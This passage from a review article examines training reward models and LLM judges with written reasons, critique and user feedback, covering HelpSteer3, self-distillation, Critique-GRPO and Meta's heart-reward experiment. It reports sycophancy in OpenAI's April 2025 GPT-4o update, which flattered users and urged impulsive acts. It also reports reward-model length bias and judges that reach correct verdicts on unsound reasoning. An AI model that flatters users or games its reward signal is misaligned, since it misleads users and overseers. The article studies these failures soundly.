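The full method did not always score highest. When Hwang and colleagues trained on four tasks without images, it scored 0.86 on pulling the larger cube, while labels only and naive reasons both scored about 0.91. In another set of tasks with more varied reasons, the full method did better on a task absent from training (0.66 against 0.55) but worse on one of the training tasks, pushing a puck round a wall (0.84 against 0.89).

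No person supplied any of these labels or reasons. In the cube tasks, a program marked whichever movement handled the larger cube as preferred and always attached the same true reason. The result with a quarter of the reasons is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since a developer could have pasted the same sentence onto the other three quarters. Accuracy rose to 0.87 when the researchers used 16 different wordings, so the method does not need one exact sentence. The task description already contained "larger cube", so the models trained on labels alone had received the same hint. The gain therefore seems to come from how the method uses the reason, more than from new information in it.

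Real annotators give vague or incomplete reasons. If someone prefers a movement because it is both safe and quick but mentions only safety, the second loss will teach the model to ignore speed.

### Human reasons against a generic penalty

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which people did provide the labels and reasons. The researchers showed annotators 350 pairs of simulated trips by an off-road robot and asked which trip was better and why. Annotators picked their reasons from a fixed list that included "safe clearance" and "shorter path". The researchers used 90 per cent of these pairs to train reward models, some of which were also trained to predict the reasons. They then trained the robot on a reward model's scores and the ordinary reward for reaching its goal.

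Some versions also used regularization, which requires no human input and here penalized scores that were very large or changed abruptly from one moment to the next. Three raters compared the resulting trips without knowing which version had produced them. These are the results when the learned score had the larger of two weights.

| Training of the reward model | Trips that reached the goal | Raters' preference rate |
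|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Labels and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Labels and regularization | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Labels, reasons and regularization | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons appear to help a great deal compared with labels only. But the generic penalty helped more, and adding reasons to it brought no further gain on the raters' measure. At the lower weight, the three improved versions were within three points of one another on that measure. Reasons had some advantage in safety, because the robot kept furthest from obstacles when training used both reasons and the penalty.

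With only 315 training pairs, a reward model can easily fit chance patterns in the data, and almost any sensible restriction on the model may help. If an experiment only compares labels alone with labels plus reasons, this benefit could be mistaken for an effect of the reasons themselves. Nayak and colleagues also used reasons in much the same way as the naive version in the cube experiment: predicting the reasons shaped the network's internal features, but the score could still depend on any feature.

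### Length as the red box

In language models, length often has the same role as redness. The best evidence here comes from a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has the same name and contains 40,476 comparisons of AI answers on general questions, science, programming and tasks in other languages. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 people took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed experience as software engineers.

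The researchers trained ordinary reward models on the choices, without the written reasons, and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error. When both answers were short, the model trained on the English data scored the correct one higher 84.6 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 59.8 per cent. The annotators may well have liked longer answers for good reasons, such as fuller explanations, but the model also rewarded length when the longer answer contained the error.

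The instructions for the programming data told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on these labels was right just 54.8 per cent of the time on JudgeBench's coding questions, which are judged only on correctness and where guessing would score 50 per cent. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the difference in criteria caused the low score. The annotators' notes might have shown which criterion decided each comparison.

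### Training a judge with a rationale it will not have later

Hong, Yu and colleagues used those notes to train LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of a person (*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, 2026). Their judges write a comparison and then give a verdict. Developers usually train such a judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. Every word of the comparison gets the same credit, so if the judge chooses the right criterion but applies it carelessly and gets the verdict wrong, training discourages both steps.

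Self-distillation gives more specific guidance:

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes its comparison and gives a verdict.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, goes through the same comparison with the annotator's rationale added to its prompt. At each token (a word or part of a word), it produces its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's.

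The judge must learn to work without the rationale because it will not have one when it is used. In one example, the annotator had called an answer "difficult to read". The judge spread its probability across several criteria, while the teacher put almost all of its probability on "Readability".

Hong and colleagues found that some positions in the text were better to learn from than others. To sort them, they used entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

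entropy shift = entropy of the judge − entropy of the teacher

If the judge gives four words an equal chance, its entropy is 2 bits. If the teacher is certain of one word, its entropy is 0, so the shift is +2 bits. The shift can also be negative. For one story, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83. The annotator's note stressed "factually verifiable" details, and the teacher, given that note, spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

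According to Hong and colleagues, large positive shifts mostly teach the judge to repeat a particular word, while negative shifts teach it a range of related criteria. They therefore left the 70 per cent of positions with the highest shifts out of the training, which is called masking. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test directly. The masked judge used a wider variety of criteria than the unmasked one, which supports it. Masking a random 70 per cent of positions also gave a lower overall score (79.55 against 82.50), so the benefit did not come simply from training on fewer positions.

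They tested the judges on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, another benchmark of this kind. These scores are for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Labels only | Rationales, all positions | Rationales, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Factuality | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
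| Mathematics, RewardBench 2 | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

Rationales helped most where the judge had to decide what mattered. In mathematics the criterion is obvious and the hard part is checking the work, so a note of one or two sentences adds little. Without masking, the gains and losses cancelled out. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters did benefit from unmasked rationales, with averages of 76.14, 77.70 and 79.04 for the three methods. The masked scores may be slightly too high, because 70 per cent was the best of the four masking levels that Hong and colleagues compared on the same benchmarks.

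These scores also do not show how much of the gain came from what the annotators wrote, because the judge trained on labels and the judges trained on rationales learned by different methods. A rationale usually reveals which answer won, so some of the benefit could come from a teacher that has access to the verdict and gives guidance at every token. The researchers could have separated these effects by training a judge with a teacher that was given only the label, or a rationale from a different example. They did swap rationales between examples, but only to analyse the teacher, and they trained no judge this way. The teacher's criteria were somewhat closer in meaning to the annotator's with the right rationale than with a swapped one (similarity of 0.713 against 0.647).

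The closest thing to a control is a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a detailed list of criteria for each example. Trained on these lists, the smaller model averaged 75.61 without masking and 77.65 with it, compared with 77.70 and 79.04 for the human notes. The lists were almost eight times as long as the notes, so extra text alone did not produce the gain. This is modest evidence that the notes' content matters, though the lists also differed in format and came with different instructions.

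### Rewarding the right reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, kept the training method the same and changed only the reward. They had GPT-5 break the HelpSteer3 rationales into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds 100 characters". Their judge had to list its reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model matched them to the human points, using each point at most once. The reward was

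(average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the annotator made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. A reward based on the verdict alone would have been 1.

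Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised a judge model's average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent at 14 billion parameters, and from 80.3 to 84.6 per cent at 30 billion. The researchers then used the larger judges to train a chat model. It scored 69.1 on a creative-writing test when trained with the judge rewarded for both, and 62.0 with the judge rewarded for verdicts alone. The gain on a set of hard general requests was only about two points, and the margins of error overlapped.

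In one of their examples, a judge chose the right response for poor reasons. A user had asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100. Annotators took this to mean 100 characters and preferred response B, partly because response A left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it credited the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Its reasons matched none of the annotators' four points. The larger o3 model counted the characters, identified the missing name and matched three of the points.

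Training on verdicts alone seems to make this worse. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the judge's match with human reasons from 25 to 21 per cent, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37. Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18 to 62 per cent. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another judge with 14 billion parameters. Training on labels raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised the share of correct verdicts that rested on unsound reasoning from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The share of all verdicts that were both correct and soundly argued fell from 44.5 to about 40 per cent, a decline that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

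However, reasons could not replace labels. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons, it learned to give good reasons and then a verdict that contradicted them.

This is stronger evidence for written reasons than Hong and colleagues' comparison, because the training method stayed the same. There is still some doubt about which part of the reward caused the gain. The new reward has many possible values instead of two, and it encourages the judge to cite specific evidence. Rewarding any specific, checkable reason might have produced part of the gain, even without human notes.

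### Reasons written by a machine

Most preference datasets contain no reasons, so several groups have asked language models to write them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. They gave a model the prompt, both answers and the label, and asked it to explain why the winner was better. They then trained a model with DPO and an added term that made the explanation itself more likely:

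loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(rationale | prompt, winner, loser)

where γ sets how much the rationale counts. With rationales, the model needed about 3,000 pairs to beat its starting version in 60 per cent of comparisons, and plain DPO needed about 9,000. GPT-4o decided the winners. On the same dataset, Orca, the average answer was less than a fifth as long as with plain DPO. The preferred answers in Orca were shorter than the rejected ones on average, yet plain DPO had still produced long answers. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness, so naming the criterion seems to have helped.

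They also tested bad rationales. A model trained on rationales shuffled between examples won less than 1 per cent of comparisons against one trained on the originals, and a model trained on rationales with the opposite meaning won 10 per cent. The content clearly matters, but these tests do not show how much good rationales add, because teaching a model to produce irrelevant explanations may damage it. Comparing a model trained on shuffled rationales with one trained on no rationales would show whether it does.

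A rationale that a machine writes from the label can't reveal anything about the annotator that the prompt, the answers and the label do not. If one annotator picks the large red box for its size and another picks it for its colour, they leave the same label, and the machine can't tell their reasons apart. The machine can add general knowledge about what people usually want. Someone looking for a box for toys probably cares about size, so guessing that reason will often be right. When an annotator has an unusual reason, though, the machine will tend to substitute a conventional one, and the dataset will contain a confident explanation that the annotator never gave.

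Just and colleagues' theory does not address this. It measures how much a rationale reveals about which answer won, given the prompt and both answers. In their simplified model, a rationale that always supports the winner gets the highest value. But an explanation written to justify a known label can support the winner every time, even if its reasoning is nonsense. In UltraFeedback, the other dataset they used, GPT-4 chose the winners, so there was no human reason to recover.

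*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system for judging images that adds a check. A large model is given the human label and writes a rationale for it, then has to recover the label using only the images and the rationale. About 72 per cent of the rationales passed, and a smaller model trained on those. The check removes rationales that don't support the label, but an invented rationale can still support it.

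On one test of image editing, the smaller model reached 80.1 per cent. A model of the same size that learned from the large model without the human labels reached 62.8 per cent. *RationalRewards* credits the gain to its way of producing rationales, but the second model also lacked the human labels, which could account for much of the gap. A version trained on the labels alone, with the same starting model and data, would be a better comparison.

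Wang, Liu and colleagues tested how well 19 models could guess the reasons annotators gave for their preferences. The best models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40 per cent of the annotators' points, though they did not see the preference label and could list only five reasons. Newer models may do better. The annotators' written reasons are also an imperfect standard, since people may not know why they preferred an answer.

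### The cost of collecting reasons

Researchers disagree about whether human-written reasons are too expensive to collect. *RationalRewards* calls them "prohibitively expensive at scale", and Wang, Liu and colleagues name the need for careful human annotation as the main limit on their method. Hong and colleagues argue, in effect, that asking for a sentence of explanation adds little to the cost, because an annotator already has to read both answers and work out which is better before choosing.

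In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation and both answers total roughly 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, which take around four minutes to read. Typing a 30-word note takes perhaps 45 seconds, less than a fifth of the reading time alone. Three notes for each of the 40,476 comparisons would take about 1,500 hours to type. That is a substantial expense when many of the annotators are specialists, but a modest share of the whole project. A note adds proportionally much more work to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window, because the user has already read the answer and the vote takes a second.

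Asking for written reasons may also improve the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier annotation studies in which asking for reasons made annotators weigh the answers more carefully. If so, a developer could benefit from collecting reasons even without training on them. It would also make the training experiments harder to interpret, because the "labels only" models trained on HelpSteer3 may have had better labels than those collected without reasons.

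Hwang and colleagues suggest that developers ask for the reason behind a label only when it is likely to resolve an ambiguity in the labels. In the example of the red and blue boxes, one or two well-chosen questions might be enough.

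## Experiments with critique in place of a verdict

Written reasons can improve a reward model or an LLM judge. Researchers can also give critique directly to the model that wrote a faulty answer and have it try again. They can vary how much detail they give about the same fault and count how often the model repairs it.

### One fault, four kinds of feedback

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran this test on 500 hard requests, many of them about programming, mathematics or logic. They assumed that OpenAI's o3 had answered the requests soundly, and had Google's Gemini-3-Flash plant an error in each answer. Gemini swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users,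 so the command would have deleted every user.

The researchers then asked a model to improve the faulty answer. The model got either no feedback or one of three short messages in the style of an impatient user. For a missing line of code, the messages might be "Doesn't work," "This won't compile, you forgot something," and "You forgot to import json." They tested Gemini-3-Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

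| Feedback | Faults repaired, Gemini-3-Flash | Faults repaired, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare verdict added 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller one. Giving the fix added 9.3 and 31.6, so the verdict alone brought about a third of the full gain. The smaller model improved most when the feedback gave the fix instead of only naming the problem, so it often failed to correct a fault even when the feedback identified it.

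"A third" is a rough figure because the researchers tested no feedback and the full fix on all 2,000 faulty answers, but the two weaker messages on only 400. The model without feedback was also instructed to look for gaps and inaccuracies, so the verdict added only the information that there was an error. This did not always help. With the verdict, Gemini-3-Flash repaired 79.6 per cent of swapped causes and effects, down from 84.8 per cent without feedback. This drop could be chance, since there were only about 100 answers for each type of error, but a model that learns only that it is wrong may also change something that was right.

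Gemini-3-Flash both planted the errors and wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always based on exact information about what was wrong. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged whether each repair had worked. On the planted errors, its judgments agreed well with a human check, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Critique may be little better than a bare verdict when the critic doesn't know what a good answer requires. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On tasks graded with a rubric, a list of requirements for a good answer, a bare verdict and critique from a model that had not seen the rubric each led to about as many repairs as starting again. Critique from a model that had seen the rubric led to many more. In programming, though, a bare verdict helped a strong model.

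Even when the critique was good, some models resubmitted the same answer, and others addressed every point but broke something that had been right.

### The dispute over real users' complaints

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied real complaints, which are messier than simulated ones. They searched two public sets of conversations with AI models, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for exchanges in which the user's next message criticized the answer or asked for something it lacked, such as a label on the y-axis of a plot. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the conversations, then wrote two new answers to the original request, one after seeing only the request and the other after also seeing the first answer and the complaint.

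A reward model compared the two new answers. In the LMSYS conversations, the answer written with the complaint won 48 per cent of the time when the reward model also saw the complaint, and 19 per cent when it did not.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 answers of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, training on the answers written with complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons and an almost identical score in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it gave worse scores in all four, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess what users have left unsaid follows such instructions less closely.

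They also trained models only on the direction of each piece of feedback, negative or positive. The models trained on the answers written with complaints did better than these in seven of eight comparisons. But they had also learned from GPT-4o-mini's writing, so the result does not show that the content of feedback is worth more than its direction.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints were useful and the scoring was at fault. When they repeated their own experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the share of repaired answers from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence by itself, because an answer counted as repaired if it dealt with the complaint, which is much easier for a model that has read the complaint. The judge's decisions also agreed poorly with the human check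 in this experiment, at 0.24 on the same scale.

Their main evidence concerns judges that compare two answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro often preferred revisions written without feedback, although these fixed fewer faults. That preference can be reasonable if both revisions fixed the fault and the preferred one was better written, so the researchers kept just the cases in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the fault.

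| Source of the fault and model revising | Cases | Judge chose the repaired answer | Judge chose the unrepaired answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini-3-Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaint, Gemini-3-Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable, because the judge's decisions about which answers were repaired matched people's more closely for those errors. Even so, the judge failed to choose the repaired answer in 45 per cent of Gemini-3-Flash's cases.

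A judge can usually spot a planted error when nothing else differs, and it chose the original answer over the faulty version at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every type of error. Two full revisions differ in many other ways, and those written without feedback changed tone and layout more. The extra polish probably distracted the judge from the error.

A further test supports this. The researchers had the model revise answers that were still faulty after one revision, both with and without feedback. In 123 cases only the revision with feedback fixed the answer, but the judge chose the fixed answer in 34.2 per cent of them.

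Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest that models overlook the faults they can't fix unaided, and that user feedback therefore contains something the models lack. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7 per cent of cases where it could repair the same fault without help, and 72.2 per cent where it had needed feedback. This fits their explanation, but the gap could also arise because subtle errors are harder both to repair and to notice, whatever the source of the feedback. The bias also varies between models. In a small trial with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the repaired answer 95.2 per cent of the time.

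This reply does not settle the dispute. Liu, Zhang and Choi used a reward model to compare their answers, and its biases may differ from Gemini's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that biased scoring caused the losses on WildBench. However, GPT-4 graded those tests and may also favour polish.

The two teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only those that would improve the answer for anyone, about 48 per cent of the total. They would exclude, for example, a complaint from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is better for that user but may be worse for most people who type the same request. It is reasonable for a reward model to score the vegan recipe lower when its input includes only the original request, so some of the losses behind the 19 per cent figure may have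 been correct.

### Feedback Descent

A model can also go through many rounds of criticism and revision. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, built a loop for this:

1. A language model writes a first version from a description of the task.
2. It writes a new version, using the best one so far and all the feedback to date.
3. An evaluator picks the better of these two versions and writes feedback on how to improve.
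4. The loop keeps the winner as the best version, adds the feedback to the list whichever version won, and returns to step 2.

The verdict determines which version survives, and the text guides the next change. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

Lee and colleagues used the loop to improve drawings, prompts and molecules. GPT-5-mini judged the drawings. After five rounds, the loop's drawings won at least half of their comparisons with directly requested drawings for every subject and style, and in most cases won all of them. For prompts, the loop performed about as well as GEPA, a method designed to improve prompts. The molecule experiment is the most useful here because the researchers also ran it without the written critiques.

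The aim was to find molecules that would bind to a particular protein and resemble a usable drug. Software estimated both qualities and combined the estimates into a score. The results are averages over six proteins.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdict and text | 9.908 |
| Verdict only | 8.168 |
| None, best of many independent attempts | 8.127 |
| Text shuffled between molecules | 7.805 |

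A verdict alone was barely better than no feedback. Adding the text moved the result from outside the top 1 per cent of a database of 260,155 compounds (a score below 8.680) to inside the top 0.01 per cent (a score above 9.761).

One protein had a much larger gap than the others, but the text would still add 1.14 points with that protein excluded. In another test, shuffling half the feedback gave better results for two of three proteins than shuffling a quarter, so small differences between runs mean little.

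The text came from chemistry software and did much more than explain the verdict. It included the molecule's measured properties, details of how the molecule might bind, and comparisons with known active compounds, none of which appeared in the version with only the verdict. The experiment shows how much a verdict can leave out when the evaluator has detailed measurements, but a forum reader who dislikes an essay may have much less to add.

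### One message against 8 to 16 comparisons

A short message can provide as much information as many votes if it states a general rule. For example, "Safety matters more than weight" applies to every possible car, while a vote between two cars directly concerns only those two.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to search for good designs, including vehicles that balance weight against safety. In each round, the decision maker answers a question generated by a language model. The language model then uses all the answers so far to predict which of two tested designs the decision maker would prefer, for up to 64 pairs. A statistical model learns from these predicted choices and proposes the next designs to test. LILO therefore still uses comparisons, but the language model infers them from the decision maker's answers.

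Averaged over ten test problems, one message per round could outperform 8 to 16 comparisons per round. The advantage was largest in the first few rounds and shrank as the other methods collected more comparisons.

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the messages using a description of the exact rule for scoring designs. Few people could describe their own preferences so precisely. The comparisons were also unrealistically accurate, since they came from the true scores and contained no mistakes.

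The finding is also based on the number of messages and comparisons, which doesn't measure how much effort each takes. If a comparison takes five seconds, 8 to 16 of them take 40 to 80 seconds, about as long as typing a message of 30 to 50 words. Comparing cars on 11 measures would take longer. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of work are hard to compare and suggest studies with human decision makers.

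### Training on revised answers

Feedback Descent and LILO leave the language model unchanged, so it could make the same mistakes on its next task. Critique can have a lasting effect only if training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output.

One way to use critique is to train the model on its revised answers. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2022. GPT-3 summarized Reddit posts, people wrote how to improve each summary, and the model produced several revisions. The researchers chose the revision that best matched the feedback and trained the model to write it from the post alone. They needed only about 100 pieces of feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), they used about 5,000 and found that critique and comparisons together worked better than either alone.

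Most later experiments have used critique from models or programs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, added critique to GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the version they built on, training then uses the difference from the group's average:

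advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

Their method, Critique-GRPO, adds a step for such cases. A critic comments on the failed attempts, the model revises them, and some of the revisions join the group. If a group contains seven failed attempts and one correct revision, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the revision when given the question without the critique.

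Zhang and colleagues tested which critiques led to correct revisions, using questions that a trained model had failed in all four attempts. The model solved 7 per cent of them when told only that its solution was incorrect, and adding the correct final answer did not help. It solved 55 per cent when given a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o. The critique could locate the error, as in Xu and colleagues' lock example, but it could also supply some of the missing working.

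The differences after training were smaller. These scores are averages over eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Feedback used for revisions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions, reward only | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| That the answer is wrong | 44.62 | 66.03 |
| That it is wrong, and the correct final answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Step-by-step critique | 47.08 | 68.26 |

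The bare verdict again appears to bring about two fifths of the gain. But telling a model that its answer is wrong adds no information to a reward of 0, so this part must come from the second attempt and other changes to the training. In a separate breakdown, 3.1 points of the 4.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from a rule that gave extra weight to unfamiliar parts of the revisions.

Comparing critique with the bare verdict is a better measure of the critique's effect, and it shows a gain of 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B. Both gains are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly three quarters of the gain came from two mathematics contests with 30 and 40 questions, where the model trained with critique got five more answers right across the two.

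Qwen3-8B reached 68.13 when it criticized its own attempts, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o, so the critic did not have to be a stronger model.

### Finding the words at fault

A revised answer gives the model something better to imitate, but training on it does not directly identify which words in the first attempt were wrong. Self-distillation, the technique Hong and colleagues used to train judges, can identify them. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that learn from feedback on their own answers.

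The model goes through its attempt again with the feedback in its prompt, and training compares the probability of each token with and without the feedback:

credit = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most of the code is still fine, so most tokens keep roughly the same probability and get a credit near 0. The tokens that extend the range to n become less likely. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.8 to 0.1, its credit would be ln(0.125), or about −2.1. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same credit.

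Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems, with feedback from a program that ran the code and reported errors and failed tests. They used a random half of the tests for training and the full set to measure accuracy. The model reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO and 42.7 per cent for a model trained on revised answers. Their method still beat GRPO when they averaged the credits for each token into one number for the whole answer, so the gain did not depend entirely on finding the tokens at fault.

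The gain came from both error reports and successful attempts. When another of the model's attempts at the same problem had succeeded, the researchers could add it to the prompt. In a shorter training run, error reports alone gave 39.9 per cent accuracy, successful attempts alone gave 42.6 and both together gave 48.3. Finding a successful attempt requires only a verdict on each one, so a verdict can pick out an example to learn from as well as raise or lower a score. On science and tool-use questions where the only feedback was whether the answer was right or wrong, this approach averaged 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 for GRPO.

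Text feedback has a clearer advantage when no attempt has succeeded yet, because every reward is 0 and there is no successful example to show the model. The researchers tested this on nine very hard programming problems, training the model on each problem while it was trying to solve it. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent attempts. When the feedback stayed in the model's prompt but its weights did not change, the figure was 35.6 per cent. However, the method depends on a model that can use feedback, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned less with this method than with GRPO.

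The form of the critique also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on another 30. With right-or-wrong rewards, 19.7 per cent of its answers were correct. With self-distillation, the figure was 30.6 per cent when the prompt contained a complete correct solution and 35.8 per cent when it contained a critique of the model's own steps. The critic was a larger model that had seen the correct solution. These are each method's best scores on the 30 test problems at any point in training, so all three are probably somewhat high.

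They explain the result by the credit each token receives. A complete solution may use different notation or take another route, which makes even the correct steps in the model's attempt look unlikely. The best critiques repeated the model's correct steps word for word and changed the solution only from the first error onwards. Writing "This step is correct" without repeating the step worked badly because training then discouraged the step that the critic had approved, although a human author would have no trouble with that comment.

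People rarely write feedback in such a careful format, but *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies self-distillation to users' ordinary replies. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets something else and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its first answer, and training uses those changes. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models trained to respond to critique may learn to follow it even when it is mistaken.

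## Reports from deployed assistants: thumbs as a training signal

Companies that run AI assistants get feedback from users without paying annotators. Some users click a thumb or an emoji under an answer, and others explain what was wrong with it in their next message. OpenAI and Meta have both trained models on the clicks, and their reports describe the effects on live products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

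On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

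According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

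OpenAI's account gives no weights, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has 70 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Several changes that each look harmless in testing could together tip the balance towards the flattering answer.

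OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment". It had changed several things at once, and its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

The decision to launch was a separate failure. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the results were good in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

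OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was partly testing the model on a signal it had also used in training. If the model had learned in training to get thumbs-ups through flattery, a good thumbs score in the test would not be reassuring.

The experts' comments were not very informative either. Their objections were mostly about tone and style, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. "Slightly off" is more informative than a thumbs-down, but a developer can't tell from it what to fix. This is also a single case, and it became known because the experts were right, so it doesn't show how often testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine.

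OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs as a reward. It still described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

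### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a cleaner test. Meta's researchers trained three versions of a Llama chat model that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. They first built a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They trained it on a million answers, 10 per cent of which had received a heart, compared with about 0.1 per cent in normal use. They then trained the chat model on this prediction and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

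| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
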